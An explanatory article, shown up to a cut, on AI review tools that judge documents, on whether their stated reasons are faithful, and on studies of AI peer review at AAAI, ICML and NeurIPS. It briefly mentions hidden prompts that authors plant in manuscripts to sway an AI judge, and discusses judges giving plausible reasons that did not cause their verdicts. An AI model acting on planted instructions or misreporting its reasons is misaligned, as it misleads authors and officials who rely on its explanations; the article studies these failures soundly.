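# Automated verdicts on documents, and how to check the reasons an AI gives for them

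## What is an automated verdict on a document, and how can its explanation be wrong?

An automated verdict on a document is a decision that software makes by reading the text, such as "pass", "needs work" or a mark out of ten. Most of this software now runs on language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text, so it can also give reasons for its decision in ordinary sentences.

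In an invented case, a city council pays a consultant to evaluate a job-training scheme. She writes a ten-page report. Before accepting it, a council officer runs it through software, which returns a one-paragraph summary followed by one line: "Needs work: the method is not described."

The software as a whole is a *review tool*, which reads a document and returns a summary, a verdict and reasons. It contains an *AI judge*, a language model instructed to score, rank or pass judgement on a text. The council has supplied a *rubric*, the written list of criteria for a good evaluation report, and one entry covers how the evaluator gathered and analysed her data. The *verdict* is "Needs work". The *explanation* is everything after the colon. Here it gives a single reason, but in other cases it might give a dozen.

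Real tools look much like this. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant offered to authors at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The assistant compared authors' answers to the conference's fifteen-question checklist with their paper. For each question, it returned a written review and a rating of either "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". It ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and only the authors saw the results. Every submission received between 8 and 13 "needs improvement" ratings.

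Peer review is the best-documented use. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one labelled AI review, with a synopsis, strengths and weaknesses but no score or recommendation. Authors whose papers reached the second round could reply, human chairs decided, and the organisers kept logs for auditing. After an experiment at the ICML 2026 conference, Dudík (2026) reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under a ban on language models admitted to using one. Schools and examiners have similar tools for marking essays, and firms have them for compliance checks. Benefit offices apply fixed eligibility rules, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) points out that a language model increasingly writes the explanation of a decision it did not make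 there. The author of a document relies on the reasons to know what to change. The editor or official relies on them to decide whether the verdict should stand, perhaps with little other information. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports a proposal that some journals drop routine human reviews and let the editor judge a dossier of the paper, an AI review and the author's response. An auditor wants to know whether the tool decides on permitted grounds.

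### Four questions about one line

Is "Needs work" the right verdict on the consultant's report? Does the report fail to describe its method? Did that omission affect the verdict? Would the verdict change if she added a description?

The answer to any one of these four questions can be no while the other three are yes, though in two of the cases this is true only with a qualification. The questions are easy to confuse because, when everything goes well, all four answers are yes. For example, the report has no account of its method, the rubric requires one, the judge marked the report down for lacking it, and adding two pages about the method earns it a pass.

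**The verdict is wrong.** A verdict is right when it follows from applying the rubric properly, even if the rubric itself is poor. Suppose the council's rubric allows a consultant to set out her method in a separate planning document, and she did. The ten pages lack a description of the method, the judge marked them down for that, and adding one would bring a pass. The explanation is accurate, but the verdict is wrong because the rubric allowed the omission. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can give a wrong answer together with a faithful account of how it got there. Such an account lets the officer find the error and overrule the verdict. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems with the NeurIPS assistant, 14 called it too strict, and some of these complaints may have been about errors of this kind.

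**The reason is false.** A stated reason is *accurate* when it is true of the document. Suppose the consultant did explain her method, but in a diagram on page 3, and the tool reads only text. It finds no method and marks the report "Needs work" for that reason. The reason is false, but the verdict is right, because her conclusions go far beyond her data. She writes out the diagram in words, resubmits, and gets a pass, even though her conclusions still go too far.

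Here the verdict was right but the reason given for it was false, although the supposed omission did affect the verdict and acting on the explanation changed it. This counts as "fixing" only in a loose sense, because the consultant put existing content where the tool would register it. On a strict reading there was nothing to fix, so the question about fixing has no answer. The new verdict is wrong, because her conclusions still go beyond her data. False reasons of this kind are common enough in practice. Inaccuracy was the most frequent complaint about the NeurIPS assistant, appearing in 20 of the 52 responses, and many of those authors objected that it had asked for content already in the paper. One reported that it had mistaken a thought experiment for a real one and asked for more detail on the set-up. The assistant also read only the first 15,000 words of long papers, and a few authors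 complained that it ignored figures.

**The reason did not affect the verdict.** Suppose the report lacks a description of its method and the rubric requires one, so the verdict is right and the reason is accurate. But the judge's verdicts depend on length, and it would have returned "Needs work" for any report this short. The missing method played no part in the verdict, and the judge produced a reason that fits the rubric only afterward. When the consultant adds two pages on method, the report passes because it is now twelve pages long.

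The verdict changed after the repair even though the missing method had not affected it, which was possible only because the repair also changed the length. If she had added the method and held everything else constant, including the randomness in the model's output, a changed verdict would have shown that the omission mattered. Real repairs rarely change only one thing. Goldberg and colleagues compared 40 pairs of first and second submissions of the same paper, and when authors rewrote the justification for a checklist answer, they at least doubled its length more than half the time. When authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, 19% of the ratings still differed, either because the manuscript had changed or because the model was inconsistent. An author who sees "Needs work" become "Pass" has therefore learned little about why she first got "Needs work".

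**Fixing the stated fault does not change the verdict.** Suppose the report does not describe its method or say where its data came from. Under the council's pass rule, which turns scores on the criteria into a verdict, either fault alone is enough for "Needs work". The judge found both faults, but the tool mentioned only the missing method. The consultant adds a description of the method and gets "Needs work" again.

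Arunkumar V gives an example based on the admission rules for public housing in the United States. A family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home fit to live in. Either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, was given the rules and the application, and it explained the refusal by the assets alone, with the correct citation. A family that relied on this explanation, brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. The decision came from written rules and the model only explained it, so we know that the explanation left out one of the two reasons for the refusal.

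It is more sensible to count a fault as having moved a verdict if it was among the things that led to it, and to treat what would happen without it as a separate question. By this definition the assets moved the decision, even though the family would have been refused without them. One could fairly use "move" only for faults whose removal would change the verdict, which would rule out this case. But then the home did not move the decision either, which oddly implies that the family was turned down for nothing in particular. The family needs to know both what led to the refusal and whether removing a fault would change it.

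### Plausible and faithful

The consultant can check whether the explanation is accurate by reading her own report. But the report contains no evidence of whether the missing method affected the verdict, because that is a fact about the tool.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. For a review tool, a faithful explanation reports what led the judge to its verdict. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the interpretation is faithful. Plausibility also varies from reader to reader. Herrewijnen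 and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis in technical language that persuades a layman while a doctor sees the flaw in it. In the diagram case, "the method is not described" convinces the officer who has skimmed the report but not the consultant who drew the diagram.

A careful reader cannot tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible by reading it. Two review tools might mark down the same report, one because it found no method and the other because the report was short. If the second tool then generates a reason from the rubric, both may return the identical explanation that the report has no method. That explanation is equally true of the report and equally convincing in both cases, but it is faithful only for the first tool, which based its mark on the missing method. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people judge an explanation's plausibility because they cannot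 judge its faithfulness. If they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering simple maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people with university degrees the later sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had mattered, and told them what the later sentence would have become without it. Participants picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the questions where people agreed most, the majority's choice was right only about 40% of the time. These numbers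 do not carry over to document review, because the study used maths problems and asked about links between sentences rather than between a reason and a verdict. Still, the texts were short, easy and fluent, and readers could barely tell which sentences depended on which.

Even if people make better decisions with the explanations than without them, the explanations may still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight was wrong about how the system had reached its answer.

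A *rationalisation* is a plausible explanation that does not report what caused the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use the word this way in *Faithful or Fabricated?* to describe AI judges whose reasons persuade people but cite features that did not cause the decision. The term does not imply that the judge intended to deceive or that the reason is false. The short report marked down for its length, for example, did lack a method. Others use the word more loosely. Herrewijnen and colleagues, for instance, call any ability to generate justifications a rationalisation capability, whether or not the justifications are faithful.

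Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model is unlikely to be capable of genuine introspection, because it writes its explanation by the same process that produces its answers and has no access to information about how a given answer came about. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of their own behaviour do, on average, help other models predict that behaviour, which is evidence against treating every explanation as invention. For some pairings of model and task, the explanations gave no measurable help. About 7% of the explanations from leading models misled every predictor, as did about 15% of those from two very small models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and researchers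 have to infer faithfulness from indirect tests.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will always diverge on some input. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Suppose the judge marked the consultant's report down partly for the missing method and partly for its length. "The method is not described" is then a faithful but incomplete explanation. It may be enough for the consultant, if adding the method would earn a pass, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the tool penalises short reports.

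## How does a review tool get from a document to a verdict?

When the council officer uploads the consultant's report, the software reads the file, condenses it, judges it on each criterion of the rubric, combines those judgements into a verdict and writes out the reasons. Some tools do this in one call to a language model, with the rubric and the whole document in a single prompt. Others make a dozen or more calls and pass the results from one call to the next. A mistake at any step can produce the same comment, "Needs work: the method is not described", so the consultant cannot tell from it which step went wrong.

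Three tools have public descriptions detailed enough to follow. The AAAI-26 conference built one to write its AI reviews. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) describe another in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. Authors used it to check their papers before submitting them to ICML and to STOC, a conference on the theory of computing. The third, OpenAIReview, is an open-source tool from the University of Chicago, which Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain and test in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. All three look for faults and leave the verdict to people, so we return to the invented report to show the step from scores to verdict.

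### Reading the file

A PDF mostly records where marks go on a page. Other software has to convert it into text, page images or both before a language model can use it, and anything lost in the conversion never reaches the model.

Models have the most trouble reading tables and equations. In early tests for AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues found that a model given only the PDF misread mathematical notation and table layouts, which caused errors in its reviews. They added a second version of each paper, produced by a program that turns page images into structured text, and told the model when to rely on each. They also converted all images to one resolution, because large figures could overflow the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Respondents to the conference's survey still complained about misread equations and tables.

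The same tool may read different things depending on its setup. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes an open-source package that works with many models. It sends the original PDF, including figures, to models on a hosted service, but other models may receive only the text and tables that a converter has extracted. If the consultant explained her method in a diagram, a model that received only the extracted text and tables would miss that explanation.

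Sometimes part of the document never reaches the judge. OpenAIReview opens each review with a paragraph of overall feedback, which the model writes from the first 8,000 characters of the paper, or roughly the first three of the consultant's ten pages. A method section on page 5 could not affect that paragraph, though a reader would naturally take it for an assessment of the whole report. In one of their tests, Nguyen and colleagues gave the tools only the first ten pages of each paper. The AI comments they print include a complaint that a proof is in an appendix "not included in the text", but the appendix may well have existed after the tenth page.

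If the upload fails and the model receives none of the document, it can still produce a fluent review and a confident verdict, because a language model generates text in response to any prompt. A check outside the model, such as a count of the words that came through, is a better safeguard than asking the model whether it has read the file. The AAAI-26 organisers inspected outputs by hand after the first 30% of papers had gone through the main stages, and later converted a few papers manually because of unusual graphics formats.

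A file can also contain text meant only for the model that judges it. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) mentions safeguards against hidden prompts, which are instructions to the model that an author plants in a manuscript.

### Summarising

The summary at the top of a review is for the reader. Some tools also keep a working summary, which they feed back into the model as it processes the rest of the document. Omitting something from this working summary can change the model's findings.

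OpenAIReview splits a paper into passages of up to about 8,000 characters and reviews them in order. For each passage, the model receives the five passages before it, the two after it, and a running summary of the paper's notation, definitions, key equations, theorems, assumptions and claims so far. A separate model call then updates the summary with anything new in the passage. The summary is limited to 4,000 tokens (pieces of text, in English usually a little shorter than a word) or a tenth of the document's length, whichever is larger.

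Suppose the consultant's report grows into a 300-page evaluation. On page 20 she writes that she interviewed only people who finished the training, and on page 250 she concludes that participants liked it. That conclusion is too broad, but page 20 is far outside the passages neighbouring page 250, so the judge can detect the problem only if the running summary includes whom she interviewed. A summary designed around definitions and theorems could easily omit that detail.

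The running summary seems to help overall. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in 24 papers from eight fields and compared OpenAIReview with a single prompt to the same model, GPT-5.5. Recall, the share of errors found, was 60% with the single prompt and 72% with OpenAIReview. It rose from 67% to 83% for false claims and from 67% to 85% for faults in experimental design or interpretation. It hardly changed for small slips within an equation (46% to 47%), as one would expect if the gain came from remembering earlier pages. But OpenAIReview also produces far more comments than a single prompt, which may account for part of the difference.

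In an earlier trial, reported in *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open*, the tool's developer, Tan (2026), compared versions of the tool on four papers in which Refine, a commercial review tool, had flagged 52 problems. Reading passage by passage without a running summary, the model made 211 comments and touched on half of the 52 flagged places. With the summary, it made only 68 comments but touched on 69%. So the summary helped, though four papers are very few and agreement with another tool doesn't show that the comments were right.

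The AAAI-26 system and Google's tool divide up the task of judging a paper but supply the whole paper at every reviewing stage, so they need no running summary.

### Judging each criterion

At AAAI-26, the model went through each paper five times. It considered the story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim), then the presentation, the evaluations, the correctness of the equations and algorithms, and the significance of the contribution. It could run Python code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web for earlier published work to judge significance. Each stage also received the findings of earlier stages, which lets the model build on them, but a misreading in the story stage can carry over into the judgement on significance.

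The most common error in judging a document is probably overlooking a fault. Biswas and colleagues measured this by having a language model plant 783 errors, one at a time, in versions of 120 published papers. A single prompt caught 43% of them, and the full system caught 64%. The full system did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). Two people then examined 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 were real faults a reviewer should catch, so some of the missed errors were hardly worth mentioning.

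Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments, and gives more computation to the harder segments. Separate reviewing models check the segments. A final model merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist.

Asking one model the same question many times can produce a long list of complaints to check and still miss a critical fault. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run lists 10 possible faults and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. Ten runs then leave someone with about 100 complaints to check and, on average, one critical fault among them. If the runs are independent, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten miss it.

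A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of 29 errors (55.2%) in 26 mathematics and computer science papers, and the review tool built on that model found 26 (89.7%). The papers came from SPOT, a collection of manuscripts whose errors later led to corrections or retractions. The 34% improvement reported in the abstract of the paper on the tool is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. One of the tested papers, on Banach spaces, contained a false claim that the single call accepted, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

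The gain is large, but the test is small and counts only the known errors that the tool found, not its false alarms. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced SPOT, recommends that a second expert check the errors a model flags. The versions that authors used at STOC and ICML ran on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the 89.7% does not describe the feedback they received.

Review tools sometimes raise false alarms. Authors in the two conference programmes reported that Google's tool sometimes called a sound proof wrong. Jayaram and colleagues say they have dealt with two other frequent complaints, outdated knowledge and misread PDFs, but are still working on this one. Users of OpenAIReview voted down 283 comments. Nguyen and colleagues judged that 109 of these described faults that were not there and only 18 came from errors in converting the file. These counts do not give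 a false-alarm rate, because users voted on only 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw.

### Combining the scores

Suppose the council's judge scores the consultant's original ten-page report out of 5 on each criterion:

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Claims supported | 4 |
| Method | 2 |
| Sources | 2 |
| Structure | 5 |
| Clarity | 5 |

The scores add up to 18, so their mean is 3.6. If the council's pass rule requires a mean of at least 3.5, the report passes. If the rule requires at least 3 on every criterion, the report fails on both method and sources. The same scores from the judge therefore lead to a verdict of "Pass" under the first rule and "Needs work" under the second.

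Under the mean rule, good prose makes up for a poor method. That is hard to defend for an evaluation, whose findings are worth little if nobody knows how the evaluator reached them, so the council would do better with the floor. But under the floor, a single score that the judge gets wrong can fail an excellent report. A weighted mean is a compromise. If method counts double, the weighted scores add up to 20 and the weights to 6, so the mean falls to 3.33 and the report fails.

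The rule also affects what a stated reason means. Under the simple mean, the consultant passes narrowly. If the judge had given her 4 for clarity instead of 5, the mean would have been 3.4 and the verdict "Needs work". An explanation written for that verdict would very likely name the method and the sources, since those scores are the lowest. But they are equally low in the version that passes. They brought the report close to failing, and the lost point for clarity changed the verdict. Under the floor, clarity could drop to 3 without changing the verdict.

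A tool can apply the rule in ordinary code, which computes the mean of the scores or checks them against a minimum. The arithmetic is then certain, and only the scores can be wrong. The typical mistake at this step is to ask the language model for an overall verdict without giving it a rule. Nobody then knows how much a clear style made up for a missing method, or whether it made up for as much in the next report. A tool can also leave the verdict to people. One from the United Nations University (UNU) scores papers, project reports and policy briefs on criteria that its users choose, and people decide whether to accept or reject them.

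Even if a review tool gives no scores, editors can turn its output into a pass rule. Nguyen and colleagues counted OpenAIReview's comments on strong and weak machine-learning papers, using citations, awards and reviewers' scores as signs of quality. With GPT-5.5, weak papers drew 22 comments on average and strong ones 16. When they paired a weak paper with a strong one, the weak one had more comments 83% of the time. An editor who noticed this might start to reject papers with long lists of comments. That would be risky because the researchers compared only papers from the top and bottom of the range, and editors most need help with those in the middle. For pairs of award-winning and rejected papers, the figure was 66%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected by chance. Ranking papers by number of comments also puts a paper with one fatal flaw ahead of a paper with two small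 ones.

### Writing the reasons, and in what order

A language model generates text from left to right, computing each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. Suppose the council's tool generates the verdict first and the reason second. The model generates a verdict *v* with probability P(*v* | *x*), where *x* is the rubric and the report, and then a reason *r* with probability P(*r* | *x*, *v*). The probability of the verdict does not depend on *r*, so if the officer switched the explanations off, the tool would return the same verdicts at the same rates. The sentence "the method is not described", written after "Needs work", therefore cannot have produced that verdict.

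A reason written after the verdict may still be faithful. The model had the whole report as input when it wrote the verdict, and the missing method may already have made "Pass" less likely. If so, the reason describes a real influence. But if the report's length had determined the verdict, the model would still have had to write some reason after "Needs work". The most likely continuation would then be a reason that fits the verdict, whether or not that reason influenced the verdict.

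If the tool asks for the reason first, the model picks *r* with probability P(*r* | *x*) and then *v* with probability P(*v* | *x*, *r*). The reason can affect the verdict, but it need not. A judge that fails every short report will write "Needs work" on a short report whatever reason it has given. Less obviously, the report's shortness may make a damning reason more likely, which may then make "Needs work" more likely. In that case the reason helps to produce the verdict but does not mention the influence of the report's length.

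Asking for the reasons first is still the better design, because only then can the written reasons affect the verdict. Some designs go further and make the model commit to its evidence before it judges. But the order on the screen may not be the order in which the model wrote things. Many recent models write long reasoning, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer. The AAAI-26 system ran GPT-5 with reasoning set to high. A verdict at the top of such an answer may therefore follow pages of hidden reasoning, while the reasons printed below it were written after the verdict. The order can also depend on a template. *OpenReviewer* (Idahl and Ahmadi, 2024) presents a model that fills in a review template supplied with the paper under review. If it fills in the fields from top to bottom, the form's designer has decided, perhaps unintentionally, whether the rating comes before or after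 the weaknesses.

When a tool makes several model calls, we have to check what went into each one. In OpenAIReview, the model writes the opening paragraph from the start of the paper, even though it looks like a conclusion drawn from the comments below it. When ordinary code applies the pass rule, the verdict certainly follows from the scores, so we have to ask instead whether the model wrote each score before or after the reasons for it.

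A review tool can also leave some of its findings out of the final text. At AAAI-26, the model drafted a review from its five sets of findings, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. For most criteria, the final review caught more planted errors than the stage devoted to that criterion. For significance, however, the stage found 53% of the 154 planted errors and the final review named only 45%, so at least 13 errors that the system had found were missing from the review. If the system had also issued a verdict, those findings could have affected it without appearing in the explanation.

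OpenAIReview merges and prunes its comments at the end, which shortened the lists by roughly 20 to 30% with two of the smaller models. Nguyen and colleagues report their main results for the lists before this step, so recall may be somewhat lower than 72% for a user who reads the shorter list.

### Who gives the verdict?

Tan separates reviewing for quality, which helps an author improve a paper, from reviewing for gatekeeping, which decides whether to accept it. He argues that every paper has limitations, so pointing them out cannot by itself justify a rejection. He built OpenAIReview to improve papers. He urges caution about tools that judge papers for acceptance, and he counts the Stanford Agentic Reviewer as one of them.

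Google's tool also gives no rankings or subjective assessments, and at both ICML and STOC only the papers' authors saw its feedback. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that it handled about 4,500 ICML papers in under two weeks in January 2026, usually within half an hour each. Of the 869 authors who answered a survey, 92.1% said they would use it again. Among those whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said they ran new experiments because of it. At STOC, where authors are more practised at proofs, 11.6% of 124 respondents reported such a gap.

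These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and the accounts do not fully agree. The retrospective reports that 73.3% of ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while Google's own paper reports 90.7% of 733. Google's paper also reports that 64.8% at ICML and 55.8% at STOC thought the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Google counts this as a strong result, but more than a third of the authors in each group did not rate the feedback that highly, and many of them presumably had to sort true complaints from false ones just before a deadline.

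The AAAI-26 pilot came closest to gatekeeping because its reviews went to the people who decided on the papers, though the reviews carried no scores. The system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper, and none replaced a human review. AAAI explained beforehand that the system would not revise its reviews after authors replied, but that human reviewers could consider the replies.

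A smaller model screened the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, clues to the authors' identity and missing parts, and the organisers inspected every review it flagged. The model was not given the papers, so it could not detect false reasons. The system's own check of its draft, and after that the readers, had to catch those. Invented references were not much of a problem. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, Biswas and colleagues found only one error, an incorrect venue.

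The survey received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Of those who rated the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points above human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 above for thoroughness. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22). In written comments, the most frequent complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

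The pooled comparisons should be read with caution because authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. An author whose paper has just had a bad review is not a neutral judge of that review, so some of the gap may reflect who answered. Biswas and colleagues report that the preference for AI reviews was weaker among reviewers and chairs than among authors.

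Among the reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would likely have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

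## How often are the verdicts and the stated faults right?

Most studies of review tools report how often the tool's verdicts agree with those of experts, because for most documents the experts' decision is the best available answer. Sometimes researchers can check the tool against an independent answer, as when they plant an error in a paper and see whether the tool finds it.

That standard is weaker than it sounds because experts often disagree with each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently judged about a tenth of the submissions. In each experiment, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021).

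Suppose two committees each accept 24 of the same 100 papers, and 12 of their choices are the same. They disagree about 24 papers and agree about the other 76. A program that rejects every paper without reading it would disagree with either committee only about the 24 papers that committee accepted, so it would also agree 76% of the time. An agreement rate of 76% could therefore come from a tool as good as a second committee of experts or from one that rejects everything.

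Researchers can distinguish the second committee from the program that rejects everything with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each side kept its own proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. For the second committee, *p*ₑ is about 0.64, so kappa is 0.34. For the program that rejects everything, *p*ₑ is 0.76, so kappa is 0.

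Scores have the same problem. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings with human ones on 1,000 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5.2 missed the human rating by 1.14 points on average. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, missed by 1.03, although Li and colleagues found its reviews much shallower. Human scores cluster in the middle of the scale, and in this test set 44% were a 6 and 26% were a 5. A program that gave every paper a 6 would miss the individual reviewers' scores by about 0.97 points on average, less than either model.

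### When most documents are sound

How far we can trust a "Needs work" verdict depends on what share of the documents are deficient, as well as on how often the tool makes mistakes. Suppose the council officer runs 1,000 reports through the tool, and 200 of them are deficient. The tool catches 80% of the deficient reports and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones.

| Verdict | Deficient | Sound | Total |
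|---|---|---|---|
| Needs work | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| Pass | 40 | 680 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 160 of the 280 "Needs work" verdicts are right, or 57%. There are four times as many sound reports as deficient ones, so even a modest error rate on the sound ones produces many false alarms. "Pass" verdicts are right 94% of the time. Overall, the tool is right on 84% of the reports, but the officer would have been right on 80% by passing everything.

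With the same error rates but only 50 deficient reports in the 1,000, the tool would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag about 143 others, so 22% of its "Needs work" verdicts would be right. With 500 deficient reports, 84% would be right. A vendor who tests the tool on a collection in which half the reports are deficient can therefore truthfully report 84% to a council that will get 57%. The percentage should also fall when consultants correct their reports and resubmit them, because fewer of the reports are then deficient.

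### Scores for accepted and rejected papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, August 2026) reports a comparison on 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, of which the conference accepted 21 and rejected 29. The researchers collected the versions that the reviewers had seen, because authors may have repaired the faults in later ones. Three models reviewed the papers without web access, so that they could not look up the decisions.

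| Mean score given by | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 |

GPT-5's scores separated the two groups somewhat, but Llama's did not separate them at all because it gave almost every paper an 8. The correlation with the average human score was 0.62 for GPT-5, 0.13 for Qwen and −0.01 for Llama.

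GPT-5's average score for rejected papers is well above the human reviewers' average for accepted ones, so an editor who applied the human pass mark to GPT-5's scores would accept nearly every paper. With a higher pass mark, the editor would still misjudge many papers, because GPT-5's scores vary within each group about as much as the two groups' averages differ.

The human row looks better than it should because the conference had those scores when it made its decisions. Fifty papers is also a small sample, and newer models have replaced all three.

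### The stated faults, one at a time

A tool can reach the right verdict and still list faults the document doesn't have, so Kim and colleagues had scientists rate each fault individually. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the journal had published the original reviews and the authors had posted the manuscript as it was before review. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. The models could open supplementary files and the authors' code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper. Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

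The scientist first judged whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the fault existed in the manuscript and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientist then scored each correct criticism from 0 to 2 for significance. If it was at least marginally significant, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

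| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was false or unclear, as was about one in six of Claude's and Gemini's. The best human reviewers did clearly better, and the worst did slightly worse, though the latter difference could be chance. But the models' correct criticisms mattered more, and GPT-5.2 had a larger share of criticisms that met all three standards than even the best human did. Claude and Gemini also led the best human on this measure, but by smaller margins that could be chance.

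Kim and colleagues regard the limit of five criticisms as a handicap for the models. The limit may also have helped the models by leading them to leave out trivial criticisms. The human reviews contained about nine criticisms on average, and one contained 72. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human review 49% of the time, and Claude's and Gemini's just over 30% of the time.

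The ratings are less reliable than the table suggests. A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, and the two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time. But most criticisms were rated correct, so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one answer dominates and comes out at 0.82. By a rough calculation from these figures, when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Averages over hundreds of criticisms are more reliable than individual ratings, but some of the criticisms rated incorrect, from humans and models alike, probably described real faults.

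The scientists also commented on the reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses and 132 about their strengths, a total of 392, although a figure caption in the paper gives 442.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI reviewer did not know what is normal in the field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep that material internally and nobody expects them to publish it. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In both groups, the criticism usually describes the document correctly but overstates how much the fault matters, so an author who checks only whether the description is correct will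 miss the mistake.

In 37 comments, the AI reviewer wrongly described something as missing from the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution did not correct for a known bias in climate models, and the expert replied that lines 489 to 496 describe the correction. According to Kim and colleagues, these errors occur because the model condenses what it has read and loses details when the paper, its supplements and its code exceed the context window.

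Among the comments on strengths, 45 praised the AI reviewers' attention to statistics and method, and 28 praised their reading of the authors' code. One expert admitted that he did not regularly read the code himself because it would take too long.

It would be badly wrong to use the human reviews as an answer key and count every AI criticism that no human made as a false alarm, though it would take much less work than checking each one. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists rated 82% of those correct. Even between human reviewers, only about a quarter of one reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper.

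### An AI reviewer against paid experts

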